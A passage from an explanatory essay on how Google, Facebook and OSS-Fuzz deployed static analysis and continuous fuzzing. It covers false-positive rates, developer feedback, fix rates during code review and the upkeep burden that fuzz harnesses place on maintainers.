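Personal settings also hid faults in the tools. Early in Tricorder's development, users could suppress individual analyzers. When the team removed this option, users complained immediately, and the team asked what was annoying them. The team learned that a C++ style checker had also been running on Objective-C files and producing useless results, so Objective-C programmers had hidden it. Another checker, for web pages, was so rarely helpful that the team turned it off.

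Tricorder now allows settings only for a whole project. Projects can turn on optional analyses that would not suit every team. One might warn that a change will make a program unable to read its own stored data, which is useful to teams that store such data and a nuisance to others. By January 2018 there were about 70 optional analyses, and 2,500 projects had turned on at least one. Some teams asked for checks that would block a change, usually custom ones with no false positives.

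Engineers outside the Tricorder team had contributed 125 of its 146 analyzers by the same date. The small team behind the FindBugs attempts had to write new checks itself, because few others at Google knew how. With Tricorder, an expert on a particular library can write a check for it and leave the rest to the platform, which two or three people maintained in 2015. Contributors have to maintain their analyzers, and the Tricorder team may remove one that annoys developers, uses too much computing power or has unaddressed bug reports.

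Most of these checks are simple, and nearly all analyze one function at a time, but they can still find bugs that are easy to miss. For example, some Java programs reduce a 64-bit number to a short code by shifting it 32 places to the right to combine its two halves. If someone later changes the variable to a 32-bit number, the program still compiles, but shifting a 32-bit number by 32 places in Java leaves it unchanged. The number then cancels itself out, so the result is always zero. Google found and fixed 31 instances of this bug with a check that uses only the variable's type.

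Google did not pursue deeper analysis because it would have required a large investment in infrastructure and much more work to suppress false alarms, and its engineers still had plenty of simple checks to write. Facebook chose deeper analysis for Infer, but its developers also acted on findings mainly when they saw them during review.

### Why Tricorder lasted and FindBugs did not

The third FindBugs attempt and Tricorder both showed warnings during code review, where a second person could see them and ask for a fix. So neither showing warnings there nor peer pressure can explain on its own why only Tricorder lasted. Tricorder had fewer unwanted warnings, used the same settings for everyone on a project and gave developers a way to complain, which suggests that design mattered more than outside pressure. But Google also changed the analyzers and delivered results faster, so it is unclear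 from this comparison which difference mattered most.

The evidence comes from the people who built the system, and they had a stake in its success. *Lessons* notes that Google's analysis teams must "demonstrate impact through hard data" to justify further investment. But the builders also reported their three failed attempts and the arbitrary origin of their best-known number.

Some of the method depends on how Google works. Nearly all its code is in one repository, with a single build system and a single review tool, so a small team can change the compiler for everyone and send fixes to every project that needs them. Most companies could not easily follow the five steps for introducing a compiler error. Managers typically don't require these tools, but developers still face some pressure from compiler errors and reviewers.

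### The same buttons at another company

*Case Study on Data-driven Deployment of Program Analysis* (Ljungberg, Åkerman and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of the approach at a company with more than 3,000 employees, where teams had broad control over their own tools. Emma Söderberg, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the Tricorder paper. The researchers' system posted 20,834 comments from seven analyzers over eight weeks.

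At first, developers clicked "Not useful" on 571 comments and marked 292 as resolved, so 66% of these responses were negative. The researchers disabled 20 categories of warning, 16 of them because of the clicks, and complaints about the worst analyzers mostly died down. But only 52 people had clicked "Not useful", and two of them made about half the clicks, so a few irritated users can decide which warnings everyone else sees.

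The review tool couldn't hide comments on lines the author hadn't changed. Ljungberg and colleagues estimate that developers fixed 28.9% of the issues on changed lines but only 5.0% of those on unchanged lines. The analyzers and developers were the same in both cases, which suggests that people are much more willing to fix what they are already working on. One developer agreed with every comment on a change but ignored them because the fixes belonged in a separate change. However, part of the gap may be accidental, because a developer who rewrites or deletes a line can remove a warning without reading it.

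Clicks were again a poor measure of use. The analyzer Flake8 posted 2,273 comments that received no clicks of either kind, yet developers appear to have fixed 163 of the issues it raised. Ljungberg and colleagues conclude that the approach may work best at companies that have central tools and can assign people to maintain the system, especially at the beginning.

### Google's later tools

Google has kept and extended the design. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports that 370 tools now post findings in Critique. The tool it describes uses a language model to read the logs of a failed test and suggest the cause, typically within a minute. Users rated it "Not helpful" in 5.8% of cases, and it ranked 14th of the 370 for helpfulness.

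Feedback had a larger measured effect on mutation testing, in which a tool plants a small fault in the code to check whether the project's tests catch it. If they don't, the developer may need a better test. In *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues report that Google's developers initially considered 85% of these findings unproductive. In one typical case, the tool changed the initial size of a list, which a programmer could test but had no good reason to. Over six years, the team used developers' feedback to write rules that suppressed such cases, and the productive share rose from 15% to 89%. The team also showed findings only on changed lines and limited how many appeared. Projects choose whether to turn the tool on (*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, 2021), and Petrović and colleagues believe that users would have opted out without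 the suppression rules.

*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct evidence of what the clicks mean. It describes a tool that uses a language model to comment on coding style and good practice. The team tested it on about 3,000 volunteers, and only 54% of the responses were positive, against a target of 80%. Some comments were correct but trivial, such as those about a missing full stop. Others linked to a page of dense guidance without making clear which part applied. The team reached the target after suppressing 22 of the rules and rewriting the explanations for the most common ones.

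At 80%, one response in five is still negative, twice Tricorder's ceiling. Only about 10% of the comments in code review received any response. Vijayvergiya and colleagues compared the code before and after review and estimated that its authors had resolved about 40% of the comments. By Google's original definition, the other 60% or so were effective false positives, three times the share of negative responses.

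In July 2023 Google also ran a randomised experiment, turning the tool on for about half of its developers. It found no statistically significant change in how long reviews lasted, how much time developers spent on them or how many rounds of comments each review took. Coding became slightly faster. Google took this as evidence that the tool did no harm and gave it to everyone that October.

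## Facebook: the same analysis ignored in one setting and used in another

Facebook came closer than Google to changing only how it delivered an analyzer's findings. In 2014 its developers ignored almost all reports from Infer, the analyzer that found the OpenSSL fault. Once the reports appeared during code review, the developers fixed most of the faults reported.

Infer grew out of academic research and a startup called Monoidics, which Facebook bought in 2013. The people who built it moved to Facebook, and most of what follows is their own account.

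### A nightly list and a review comment

At first, Infer ran once a night on all the code of Facebook's Android app and produced a list of issues. According to TechBeacon's *How Google and Facebook do code analysis*, the Infer team read through the list and used the company's issue tracker to assign 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Developers fixed almost none of them, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false, which would have met Coverity's target.

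The team then ran Infer on each code change submitted for review and posted its findings as comments on the relevant lines. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, the analysis and its false-positive rate were the same as before, but the fix rate rose to over 70%. The effect lasted at least into 2015, when Facebook released Infer as open source and reported a recent fix rate of around 80%.

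This surprised the Infer team but not the developers, who offered two explanations. One was the effort of switching context. A developer who receives a report about unrelated code has to put their current task aside, work out what the other code does, and later return to the first task. During review, they are already thinking about the change and have opened the review tool to discuss it.

The other was relevance. The person who wrote an old bug may have left the company, and anyone else who knows the code may have moved on to other work. If a change introduces a bug, the person who made the change is usually the right one to fix it.

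### What else changed

Others now cite the result as evidence for reporting bugs during code review. *InferFix* (2023), which describes a tool for repairing bugs that Infer finds, calls it "a study conducted at Meta" (Facebook's later name), which makes it sound more formal than it was. The original account is a few paragraphs long, with no exact counts of fixes and no comparison group that kept receiving the nightly list.

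The small number of issues in the first setting is not a serious weakness in itself. If developers had an independent 70% chance of fixing each of 20 issues, the probability that they would fix two or fewer would be less than 1 in 20 million.

The age of the bugs is a bigger problem. The nightly run covered the whole app, so many of its findings were probably old, while the review comments normally covered only issues that the change had introduced. Peter O'Hearn, one of Infer's creators, mentions the focus on new bugs when restating the result (O'Hearn, in *Formal Reasoning*). Google's developers considered 74% of new mistakes real problems, but only 21% of old ones. If fix rates at Facebook differed in the same proportion, a 70% rate for new bugs would mean about 20% for old ones. At that rate, there would be about a one in five chance of developers fixing two or fewer of 20 old bugs. Age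 and chance could therefore explain the whole gap, even if switching context had no effect.

The Infer team assigned issues by hand and may have sent some to the wrong people. Facebook's *Fix Fast*, which describes a later effort to speed up repairs, reports that tasks with three or more owners spent close to half their time being passed from one owner to another. But wrong assignments alone would explain why almost nothing was fixed only if the team had chosen the wrong person very often.

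*Fix Fast* also mentions that an engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting. A report in the issue tracker competes with all of them, while a review comment concerns a change that its author wants to finish. Reviewers can see the comment too and may expect a response. Facebook also estimates that developers can fix a defect in hours if they find it during review, but may need days once it reaches users.

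False alarms can't explain the difference if their rate was the same in both settings. The accounts also don't mention any order from managers to act on Infer's reports. Context switching, relevance, the age of the bugs, competing tasks and the presence of a reviewer all remain possible causes. *Moving Fast with Software Verification*, an earlier paper by the Infer team (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues), cites context switching as a cause, "amongst other reasons".

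Ljungberg and colleagues' trial helps a little to separate these conditions, because all its comments appeared in code review and developers still fixed far fewer issues on unchanged lines than on changed ones. So putting a report in the review tool isn't enough if it concerns code the author hasn't touched. A company choosing between a nightly list and review comments may not need to know more, since moving to review changes all these conditions at once. It would need to know more if it wanted to make the nightly list work.

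### How Infer analyses only the change

Infer's results could appear as review comments only because the analysis could finish during the review. A full analysis of the mobile apps could take over four hours in 2015. The team wanted comments to appear within 10 minutes on average, and later allowed 15 to 20, including the time to fetch and build the code.

Infer saves time by keeping a summary of each procedure, a named piece of code that other code can call. The summary lists what must be true for the procedure to run safely and what will be true when it finishes. Infer works out both parts itself, so programmers don't have to write them. These are the lines from OpenSSL that contain the fault:

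```c
revtm = X509_gmtime_adj(NULL, 0);

i = revtm->length + 1;
```

Infer finds the fault as follows:

1. It starts with the innermost procedures and works outwards. Several calls below `X509_gmtime_adj`, it finds a procedure that can return null.
2. It records this in that procedure's summary, then in the summary of each procedure that passes the result on, up to `X509_gmtime_adj` itself.
3. It analyses the lines above. The first may store null in `revtm`, but the second needs a real address there, so Infer reports a possible crash.

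The third step uses only the summary of `X509_gmtime_adj`, not the code beneath it. This approach is compositional: Infer builds its result for a program from its results for the parts. At Facebook, the nightly run stores summaries for the whole app. When a programmer submits a change, Infer re-analyses only the procedures that changed and those that depend on them. It can reuse the stored summary if someone edits the two lines above, but it has to update the summaries that relied on the old behaviour if the innermost procedure is changed so that it never returns null.

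Infer also has to identify which issues are new. It analyses the code before and after the change and gives each issue a hash, a short identifier computed from the type of bug and the parts of the error message that don't depend on location. If the same hash appears before and after the change, Infer leaves the issue out of its comments. Comparing line numbers wouldn't be enough, because if a programmer adds ten lines near the top of the OpenSSL file, the fault moves from line 2780 to line 2790 and would look like a new one.

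The matching is imperfect, since renaming a file or a method can make an old issue look new. (It would be harder still for an AI agent, which may fail in the same way twice but leave two quite different transcripts.)

### Deep analysis and simple checks

Google's simple checks would mostly miss a fault like the one in OpenSSL. Facebook's engineers argue that such faults are too common to ignore. In 2017 they looked at several categories of bugs that developers had fixed. For null pointers, data races and security flaws, more than half of the fixed bugs spanned several procedures.

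The argument is stronger for mobile apps. Facebook can repair its website within hours, but a corrected app helps only the people who install it. Calcagno and colleagues add that an error in one part of a mobile app will often shut down the whole app.

The figure of more than half covers only bugs in selected categories that developers fixed, so it doesn't show what share of all bugs needs deep analysis. Google's decision to keep to simple checks still makes sense for a company without specialists. Facebook had gained its specialists by acquiring Monoidics, and it had enough important code to justify paying them. It also uses many simple checks.

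### RacerD: a tool reshaped for a deadline

In a data race, two parts of a program use the same piece of memory at the same time, at least one of them changes it, and nothing controls the order, so the result depends on timing. Facebook's *Multithreaded rendering on Android with Litho and Infer* describes a data race that replaced the background of the "Add Friend" button with angry faces in a version of the app that only employees had.

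In early 2016, the Infer team began work on a tool to prove programs free of data races. They expected even a proof of concept to take a year or two. But late that year, engineers working on News Feed in the Android app asked for help. They were about to split its sequential work into threads, which run at the same time. Hundreds of existing classes (units of Java code) had not been written for this, and checking them all by hand would have taken too many people.

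The Infer team gave up on the proof and agreed on a more modest tool with the News Feed engineers. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018), in *RacerD*, list its requirements:

- It should report races that developers find useful and respond to.
- It should follow races through any number of nested procedure calls.
- Programmers should not have to mark which lock protects which data.
- It should report within 15 minutes on a change to a codebase of millions of lines.
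- It should handle the simple kinds of locking found in most of the code, but could ignore intricate ones.

Having programmers mark the locks would have made the tool easier to build but left the News Feed engineers with most of the work. The last requirement allowed the team to leave out difficult cases. For example, RacerD reports no races on data marked `volatile`, a Java keyword for values that threads share. Facebook's *Open-sourcing RacerD* says that this misses some real races, but that programmers' usual mistake is to forget the keyword altogether.

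A small group of experts converted the classes in a few months, and scrolling in News Feed became more than 5% faster. Developers resolved over 2,500 of RacerD's reports in the year to March 2018. Benjamin Jaeger, one of the Android engineers, said the conversion would not have been "tenable" without Infer.

Most of these reports came through code review, but some developers ran RacerD on an existing class before converting it and worked through the warnings. Infer's nightly list also covered existing code, and developers ignored it, so developers will fix old faults from a list when doing so is part of a job they have already taken on. The faults also mattered more during a conversion, because code that is harmless in a single thread can cause races once there are several.

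Coverity had dropped its checks for concurrency errors because users found the reports too hard to understand. But Facebook's developers told the Infer team that they appreciated RacerD's reports because such errors are hard to find by other means. RacerD's reports also show the chain of calls leading to each of the two conflicting uses of memory, which probably made them easier to follow.

### Why Facebook counts fixes

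RacerD's fix rate was about 50%, but a report can be correct without counting as fixed. A developer may fix the problem in a later change, or the cause may lie in another team's code. To estimate the size of this effect, Blackshear and colleagues looked at a check for values that a C++ program stores but never uses. In theory this check has no false positives, yet its fix rate was only 70%. They concluded that such factors lower any fix rate at Facebook by about 30 points. That leaves roughly 20% of RacerD's reports as false positives (100 − 50 − 30).

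The subtraction gives only a rough estimate. If developers fix 70% of real reports and no false ones, a 50% fix rate means that 71% of the reports (50 ÷ 70) are real and 29% are false. Blackshear and colleagues expect RacerD's tax to be higher than 30 points, which would lower that estimate, and their samples of ignored reports also suggested about 20%. On the other hand, hundreds of the "fixes" only added notes to the code about which threads would use it, and some of those may have been responses to false reports.

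Blackshear and colleagues do not claim a definite false-positive rate because, quite often, neither the programmer nor the reviewer could tell whether a report was right, even after hours of inspection. This is another reason Facebook counts the reports that people act on and the missed bugs that are later found, for instance through crash logs, security reviews or reports from outsiders.

During the News Feed conversion, the team learned of only three data races that RacerD had missed and that reached the released app, all because of errors in RacerD's own code. In another case, developers reported a missed bug that RacerD had flagged, but they had misunderstood the warning. Data races are hard to notice and reproduce, so there may well have been others that nobody traced.

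### Zoncolan: findings for security specialists

Zoncolan looks for security and privacy flaws in the more than 100 million lines of code behind Facebook's website. It follows data from the places where outsiders can enter it to the places where it could do harm. In one example, the website builds the address for a form by adding a username to the end. An attacker can supply `../../users/delete_user/` as the username, which redirects the form so that submitting it deletes the user's account. Zoncolan flags this code because the username can reach the address unchecked.

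The full list of alarms goes to security engineers, who filter it on a dashboard and file tasks for the product teams. Few of Google's developers visited the FindBugs dashboard, but for these specialists, searching for flaws is the job. Alarms about new code can take a shorter route. If a category of alarm is reliable enough, Zoncolan comments directly on the change. Less reliable alarms go to the security engineer on call, who can block the change, and the least reliable only join the full list. Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019) breaks down the more than 1,100 serious issues that the tool helped find in 2018:

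| Who received the issue | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The author of the code | Usually before it joined the main codebase | 46% |
| The security engineer on call | Before it joined the main codebase | 33% |
| Other security engineers | Usually afterwards | 21% |

Facebook accepts more false alarms from Zoncolan because a missed flaw could expose people's private data or let an attacker into its systems. A false alarm also does less harm when a specialist sees it first, since it takes up one person's time and does not lead thousands of other developers to ignore the tool. The specialist reports the mistake to Zoncolan's developers, who refine the rule. By 2019 about a third of the categories were precise enough to run on code changes.

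*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* gives Zoncolan's action rate as above 80% in one place and close to 80% in another. This isn't directly comparable with Infer's fix rate, because a security engineer filing a task counts as an action even before the bug is fixed. Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs found over six months, more than either manual reviews or the bug bounty programme. Of the severe bugs it detected, 211 came from checks on code changes and 122 from the full list. Facebook knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan missed among the types it was built to detect.

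Facebook (2021) later reported that its automated tools helped detect more than half of the security bugs it found in the first half of that year.

Ordinary developers may also accept many false alarms if they can dismiss them quickly. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write tests for risky code changes. Over about six weeks in 2025, the team sent 41 engineers a short chat message asking whether a behaviour change revealed by a test was intentional. Eight of the messages concerned real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures.

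About 80% of the messages were therefore unconfirmed or false alarms, far above Google's 10% ceiling, but the engineers reported that dismissing one took only a few minutes. At five minutes each, the 33 messages that found no confirmed bug would have taken less than three hours in total. But these were occasional questions from colleagues, sent after automatic filters had removed many doubtful cases. Engineers might be less patient with an automated tool that was wrong four times out of five on their everyday changes.

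## OSS-Fuzz: continuous fuzzing offered free to open-source projects

Developers at Google and Facebook had colleagues who were paid to run the analyzers, reduce false alarms and help repair old code, but most open-source projects have nobody in that role. OSS-Fuzz, which Google launched in 2016, does much of this work for free by continuously fuzzing projects that have many users or that matter to the world's computing infrastructure. The launch followed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that exposed private data in servers' memory and went unfixed for two years.

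By May 2025, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities (bugs that attackers could exploit) and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects, according to *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2026). *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service was fuzzing 1,320 projects that August.

### From enrolment to a confirmed fix

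To enrol, a project writes at least one fuzz harness. For a library that opens images, the harness could be as short as this, where `parse_image` is the library's own function:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_image(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls the outer function again and again with different bytes in `data`. The project also supplies three files. One gives contact details and the choice of fuzzers, one describes the software environment the program needs, and one is a script that builds the program. OSS-Fuzz then does the following:

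1. It downloads and builds the latest code, once a day by default, so maintainers don't have to remember to test it.
2. It runs the fuzzers on Google's computers, so the project needs no machines of its own. The fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and alter it to make further inputs.
3. When an input causes a crash, it checks whether an earlier report covers the same bug. This spares maintainers from reading the same report many times.
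4. It cuts the input down to a small version that still causes the crash, which leaves less to examine.
5. It runs that input on older versions to find where the crash first appeared, halving the range each time. About ten runs are enough to search 1,000 changes.
6. It files a private report with the reproducing input attached, so a developer can trigger the crash at will.
7. It runs the input again on later versions and marks the bug as fixed once the crash stops.

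In binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs, OSS-Fuzz found a number that grew too large for the space reserved for it. It traced the fault to changes made between 17 and 19 December 2019 and reported it on 10 January. It confirmed the fix the next day and made the report public 30 days later.

A programmer who doubts an OSS-Fuzz report, as some of Coverity's users doubted its reports, can run the reported input and watch the program crash, although the crash doesn't show whether the bug matters.

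OSS-Fuzz also puts some outside pressure on projects by publishing each bug 90 days after finding it, or 30 days after the fix if that comes sooner. Google pays rewards to projects that raise their coverage (the share of the code that the fuzzer's inputs execute) by at least 10% or bring it above 50%. Görz and colleagues found that only around a third of projects exceeded 50% coverage, so the money hasn't led to thorough testing in most projects.

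### What developers do with the reports

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs from 316 projects, reported between May 2016 and October 2020. Developers had fixed 78% of them. Half of the fixes came within 5.3 days of the report and 90% within 90 days. Developers fixed 71% of all reported bugs within 90 days.

That is close to Infer's fix rate during code review at Facebook, even though OSS-Fuzz files its reports in an issue tracker, and Facebook's developers had ignored Infer's nightly findings when they were filed that way. So a tool can achieve a high fix rate without reporting bugs during code review. Developers may have responded better here because the reports came with proof, the projects had signed up for them, and a deadline applied. It may also have helped that the bugs were often recent, with a median of five days between the crash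 first appearing in the code and OSS-Fuzz reporting it.

Ding and Le Goues classed 13% of the bugs in their data as flaky, meaning the input did not reliably reproduce the crash. Developers left 86% of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. Both kinds of report came from the same service and carried the same deadline, so the difference is probably due largely to the lack of a reliably reproducible crash.

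It may not be due entirely to that. Some flaky reports may reflect a temporary shortage of computing resources and not a fault in the program. OSS-Fuzz also confirms fixes by running the input again, which works poorly if the input only sometimes causes a crash, so some of the "unfixed" bugs may have been fixed. But the gap is very large, and other users of fuzzers describe the same difficulty. The researchers behind *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) used the fuzzer AFL++ and found it hard to tell which of the reported crashes and hangs they could reproduce. (Failures of AI agents are likely to resemble the flaky bugs.)

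Timeouts, where the program takes too long to finish, were the most common type of bug and among those developers were least inclined to fix. Nearly a third were flaky, meaning they could not be reproduced reliably. Developers left 21% of the non-flaky timeouts unfixed and took a median of 10 days to fix the others. Timeouts are usually less dangerous than memory errors, and developers have to wait for the program to time out each time they reproduce one.

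The danger a bug posed only partly explains how quickly developers fixed it. They took a median of 2.8 days to fix bugs that let a program write outside its allotted memory, which can allow an attacker to run their own code. But they were just as quick to fix divisions by zero, which are usually far less serious, and slightly quicker to fix memory leaks. Ding and Le Goues suggest that these bugs may be easier to fix.

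The 90-day deadline seems to have had a limited effect. About 5,000 bugs were still unfixed after it passed, and the median unfixed bug had been open for 437 days. When developers did fix a bug, they usually did so long before the deadline, although some teams may have acted early because they knew it was coming.

*What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) found an even faster response, with a median of two days between the report and the fix. It also found that the median bug had been in the code for 324 days before it was fixed, which seems to conflict with the five days that Ding and Le Goues measured between a bug's appearance and its detection.

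The two studies measured time from different starting points. Ding and Le Goues used the version in which OSS-Fuzz's tests first showed the crash. Keller and colleagues worked backwards from the fix to the change that had probably introduced the faulty code, which could be much older. They could trace 8,114 bugs from 44,102 reports, so the traced bugs may not be typical. Of these, 47% were older than the project's first OSS-Fuzz report.

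Only 46% of the fixes came from the developer who introduced the bug. So, despite Facebook's experience with Infer's nightly list, other people also seem willing to fix a bug quickly if the report gives them enough information.

### The burden on maintainers

Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, studied 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects, each with at least a year's worth of coverage reports. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects. The share fell to 20% in the second session and below 5% by the 26th, then settled at about 2%. At that rate, a project with one session a day could expect about eight sessions a year to find a bug. The real number of reports would be higher, because Shirai and colleagues counted only bugs that developers later fixed.

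A new project should therefore expect a lot of work at the start and, on average, much less later. But Ding and Le Goues found that many projects had quiet periods and then received a large batch of reports in a short time. They warn that such a batch can overwhelm developers and make them defensive.

The work can also fall on a few people. Keller and colleagues first examined systemd, which starts and manages other programs on many Linux systems. Its developers fixed more than 100 of 139 reported issues within a week, but only a small group of contributors regularly made the fixes.

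Maintainers don't always prioritize the bugs that hinder fuzzing. Some bugs occur so often that they stop the fuzzer from testing the code beyond them. OSS-Fuzz labels these "fuzz blockers" and advises maintainers that fixing them will improve testing. Yet developers took a median of 12 days to fix them, compared with 4 days for other bugs. Ding and Le Goues suggest that the service could work around some of them automatically, for instance by temporarily turning off the check for memory leaks.

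Automation has already helped with another neglected task, adding vulnerabilities to public databases. Security tools often rely on a public list called CVE, but someone has to request each entry. Ding and Le Goues found entries for only 98 of the 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs. Most of those bugs were not security flaws, but even if only a fifth were, close to the 21% Keller and colleagues give for their own data, the 98 would be about 2% of them. OSS-Fuzz's security bugs now go automatically into OSV, another public database, so maintainers don't have to file anything.

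All these reports at least come from a crash that a machine observed. If a stranger sends a bug report, perhaps written by a language model, without an input that reproduces the bug, the maintainer has to find out whether the bug exists.

### Builds that stop working

When a fuzzer stops running, it also stops reporting bugs, and a maintainer could easily assume there are none to report. Nourry, Kashiwa and colleagues (2024) collected 1.2 million OSS-Fuzz logs for *My Fuzzers Won't Build* to find out how often the first step, building the program and its harnesses, fails.

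Nourry and colleagues could use 968,922 of the build logs, and 9.4% of those builds had failed. The median project had a failure rate of 4.8%. Three-quarters of the failures ended within a day and 95% within two days, which the researchers take as a sign that most projects watch their builds closely.

That may give the projects too much credit. In 74% of cases the next build worked, and some of these failures may have gone away by themselves, for example when a server came back up. The repair times also leave out builds that were still broken when the data ended, so they exclude projects that had given up.

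The 9.4% failure rate may also be too low. Nourry and colleagues discarded 247,644 logs because the build had crashed before the log recorded which project it belonged to. Counting all of these as failures would raise the rate to about 28%. Many of the crashes may have come from faults in Google's system rather than in the projects, but they would still have left the fuzzer without a new version to test.

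To find the causes, three researchers examined one failed build from each of 677 projects. The most common causes were problems with the corpus of inputs that the fuzzer starts from (99 cases), failed downloads (97) and compiler problems (65). Some failures originated outside the project. A compiler update could break many projects' builds at once, even if their developers had changed nothing.

Coverity paid a full-time team to deal with this sort of problem. OSS-Fuzz's staff fix failures on their own side, but the projects must fix the rest, and some stop trying. ClickHouse, a database under active development, stopped maintaining its fuzzing build in December 2021. Its developers later repaired it, but by the end of 2023 they had neglected it again, and it had not worked since May.

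### Harnesses that fall behind the code

A harness can also keep building correctly while testing less and less of the program. If the image library's developers add a new format with its own function, the harness above will still call `parse_image` and may never reach the new code.

Görz and colleagues studied how often this happens. They collected data on 510 C and C++ projects from October 2016 to October 2024 and kept the 342 with enough history. These projects had 9,609 harness versions in total. For each version, the researchers tracked coverage and the number of bugs found until the developers next changed the harness.

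On average, the harnesses lasted surprisingly well. Coverage fell only slightly, and the rate of bug discovery stayed fairly steady after an initial burst. But about 5% of harnesses lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update, and that share grew with time.

These results apply only to harnesses that still worked. Görz and colleagues excluded those that had stopped building altogether, and 18% of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds. The projects also tended to be mature and to add little new code. A young project that changes quickly would probably have to update its harnesses more often.

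Updating a harness seems to help. The rate of bug discovery rose in the days after an update, and projects that updated their harnesses more often found more bugs. The second result is weaker than it looks because Görz and colleagues divided the numbers of updates and bugs by the number of lines changed. Two quantities divided by the same number tend to rise and fall together even if they are otherwise unrelated.

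The researchers also investigated 322 cases, most of them lasting falls in coverage of at least 5%:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Errors in measuring coverage, linked to very small collections of inputs | 158 |
| New or changed code in the project or its harness | 71 |
| Code from other projects included in the figures | 47 |
| Some harnesses no longer built | 27 |
| Other or unclear | 19 |

So a maintainer who looked into every drop in coverage would often have found a problem with the measurement. One project's reported coverage dropped by 93% when the report began to include 42,000 lines from two outside libraries alongside the project's own 255 lines, although the testing of its own code may not have changed. In many of the 158 cases, OSS-Fuzz had run out of time or memory while measuring coverage but recorded the partial result as a success.

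Real losses of coverage could go unnoticed for a long time. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, included a copy of OpenSSL in its fuzzing build, and at the end of 2022 that copy stopped building. Some of curl's harnesses still worked, so the build as a whole did not fail and OSS-Fuzz gave no warning. The fuzzing was largely ineffective for about a year, until the developers fixed it in early 2024. They wrote that they had "accidentally drastically shrunk the fuzzing coverage" without noticing.

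By any simple measure of adoption, curl was using continuous fuzzing throughout that year, since it had enrolled, its fuzzers ran every day, and its developers would have received a report of any crash. Görz and colleagues have since worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to add a warning when an individual harness disappears.

### Bugs that survived years of fuzzing

Even a working setup can miss serious bugs. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes three projects in which security researchers found vulnerabilities after OSS-Fuzz had fuzzed them for years.

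GStreamer, which Ubuntu Linux uses to play media files, had been enrolled in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. It had only two active fuzzers, which covered about 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage. The researcher blames the lack of human supervision, since someone has to check which code the fuzzers miss and write new harnesses to cover it. He also thinks many developers treat enrolment as a formality and then feel "protected by Google", though he did not measure this.

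Poppler, which displays PDF files, had 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage. But Evince, the document viewer that uses Poppler on Ubuntu, also relied on a library for the DjVu document format, and the OSS-Fuzz build didn't include that library. The researcher found a critical vulnerability in it. A colleague showed that an attacker could use the vulnerability to take over a computer if the victim opened a malicious file.

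Researchers still found new vulnerabilities in Exiv2, which reads and writes image metadata, after more than three years of fuzzing. According to GitHub, this is because people who fuzz media software concentrate on the code that reads files and neglect the code that writes them.

Higher coverage would have helped in these cases, but coverage only records whether the fuzzer has run a line of code. GitHub gives an example from a simple web server, which comes down to this calculation:

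`size = content_length / (4312 - padding)`

If the sender of a request sets `padding` to 4312, the program divides by zero and crashes. The fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without trying that value, yet the line with the division counted as covered from the first run. The researcher therefore also guides the fuzzer towards different values of important variables, but someone has to choose those variables.

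Fuzzers will almost never find bugs that require very large inputs or long runs. To try hundreds or thousands of inputs per second, they keep the inputs small and stop any run that takes too long. One bug in the library libxml2 appears only with an input larger than 2 gigabytes, and one in Poppler took 12 hours to trigger.

These three projects show that a project can be enrolled for years while much of its code goes untested. GitHub chose them because fuzzing had missed something in each, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

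### What developers still find hard

OSS-Fuzz provides the computers, but the project's developers still have to write the harnesses and get everything to build. In *The Human Side of Fuzzing*, Nourry, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) studied which parts of fuzzing give developers trouble. They read 829 GitHub discussions, 266 of which described a real difficulty, and surveyed 106 people who used fuzzing.

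In the discussions about fuzzing itself, the most common difficulty was setting up, building or using the fuzzer (about 18%), followed by fuzzers that did not work with the project's environment (13%) and bugs or build failures that developers could not reproduce (11%). One respondent complained bitterly about build systems.

The survey ranked the problems differently. The most common was getting the fuzzer to produce suitable inputs or reach a particular part of the program, which 55% of respondents said they faced often or always. Nourry and colleagues think people go to GitHub mainly when something visibly breaks. If a fuzzer runs without errors but never gets past the first check in the program, they have nothing obvious to report.

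Ninety-seven discussions were about difficulties with using OSS-Fuzz itself. The most common difficulty was a mismatch between the project's software and Google's, for example when a project needed a newer compiler than OSS-Fuzz offered. Some developers couldn't open reports on their own project because they weren't registered as maintainers. Others found that the tracker still listed bugs they had already fixed.

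The researchers recruited survey participants in places where people already discuss fuzzing, and only 7% of those invited completed the survey. The results are therefore weak evidence about developers who never tried fuzzing or who gave up early.

Fuzzer developers also turn down tools that would be hard to maintain. *A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) surveyed 405 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2024 and found 60 that extended AFL++, one of the fuzzers OSS-Fuzz supports, or its predecessor, AFL. AFL++'s developers had adopted few of these extensions, mainly because others couldn't reproduce the results, the extensions relied on complicated outside software, or they offered too little practical benefit.

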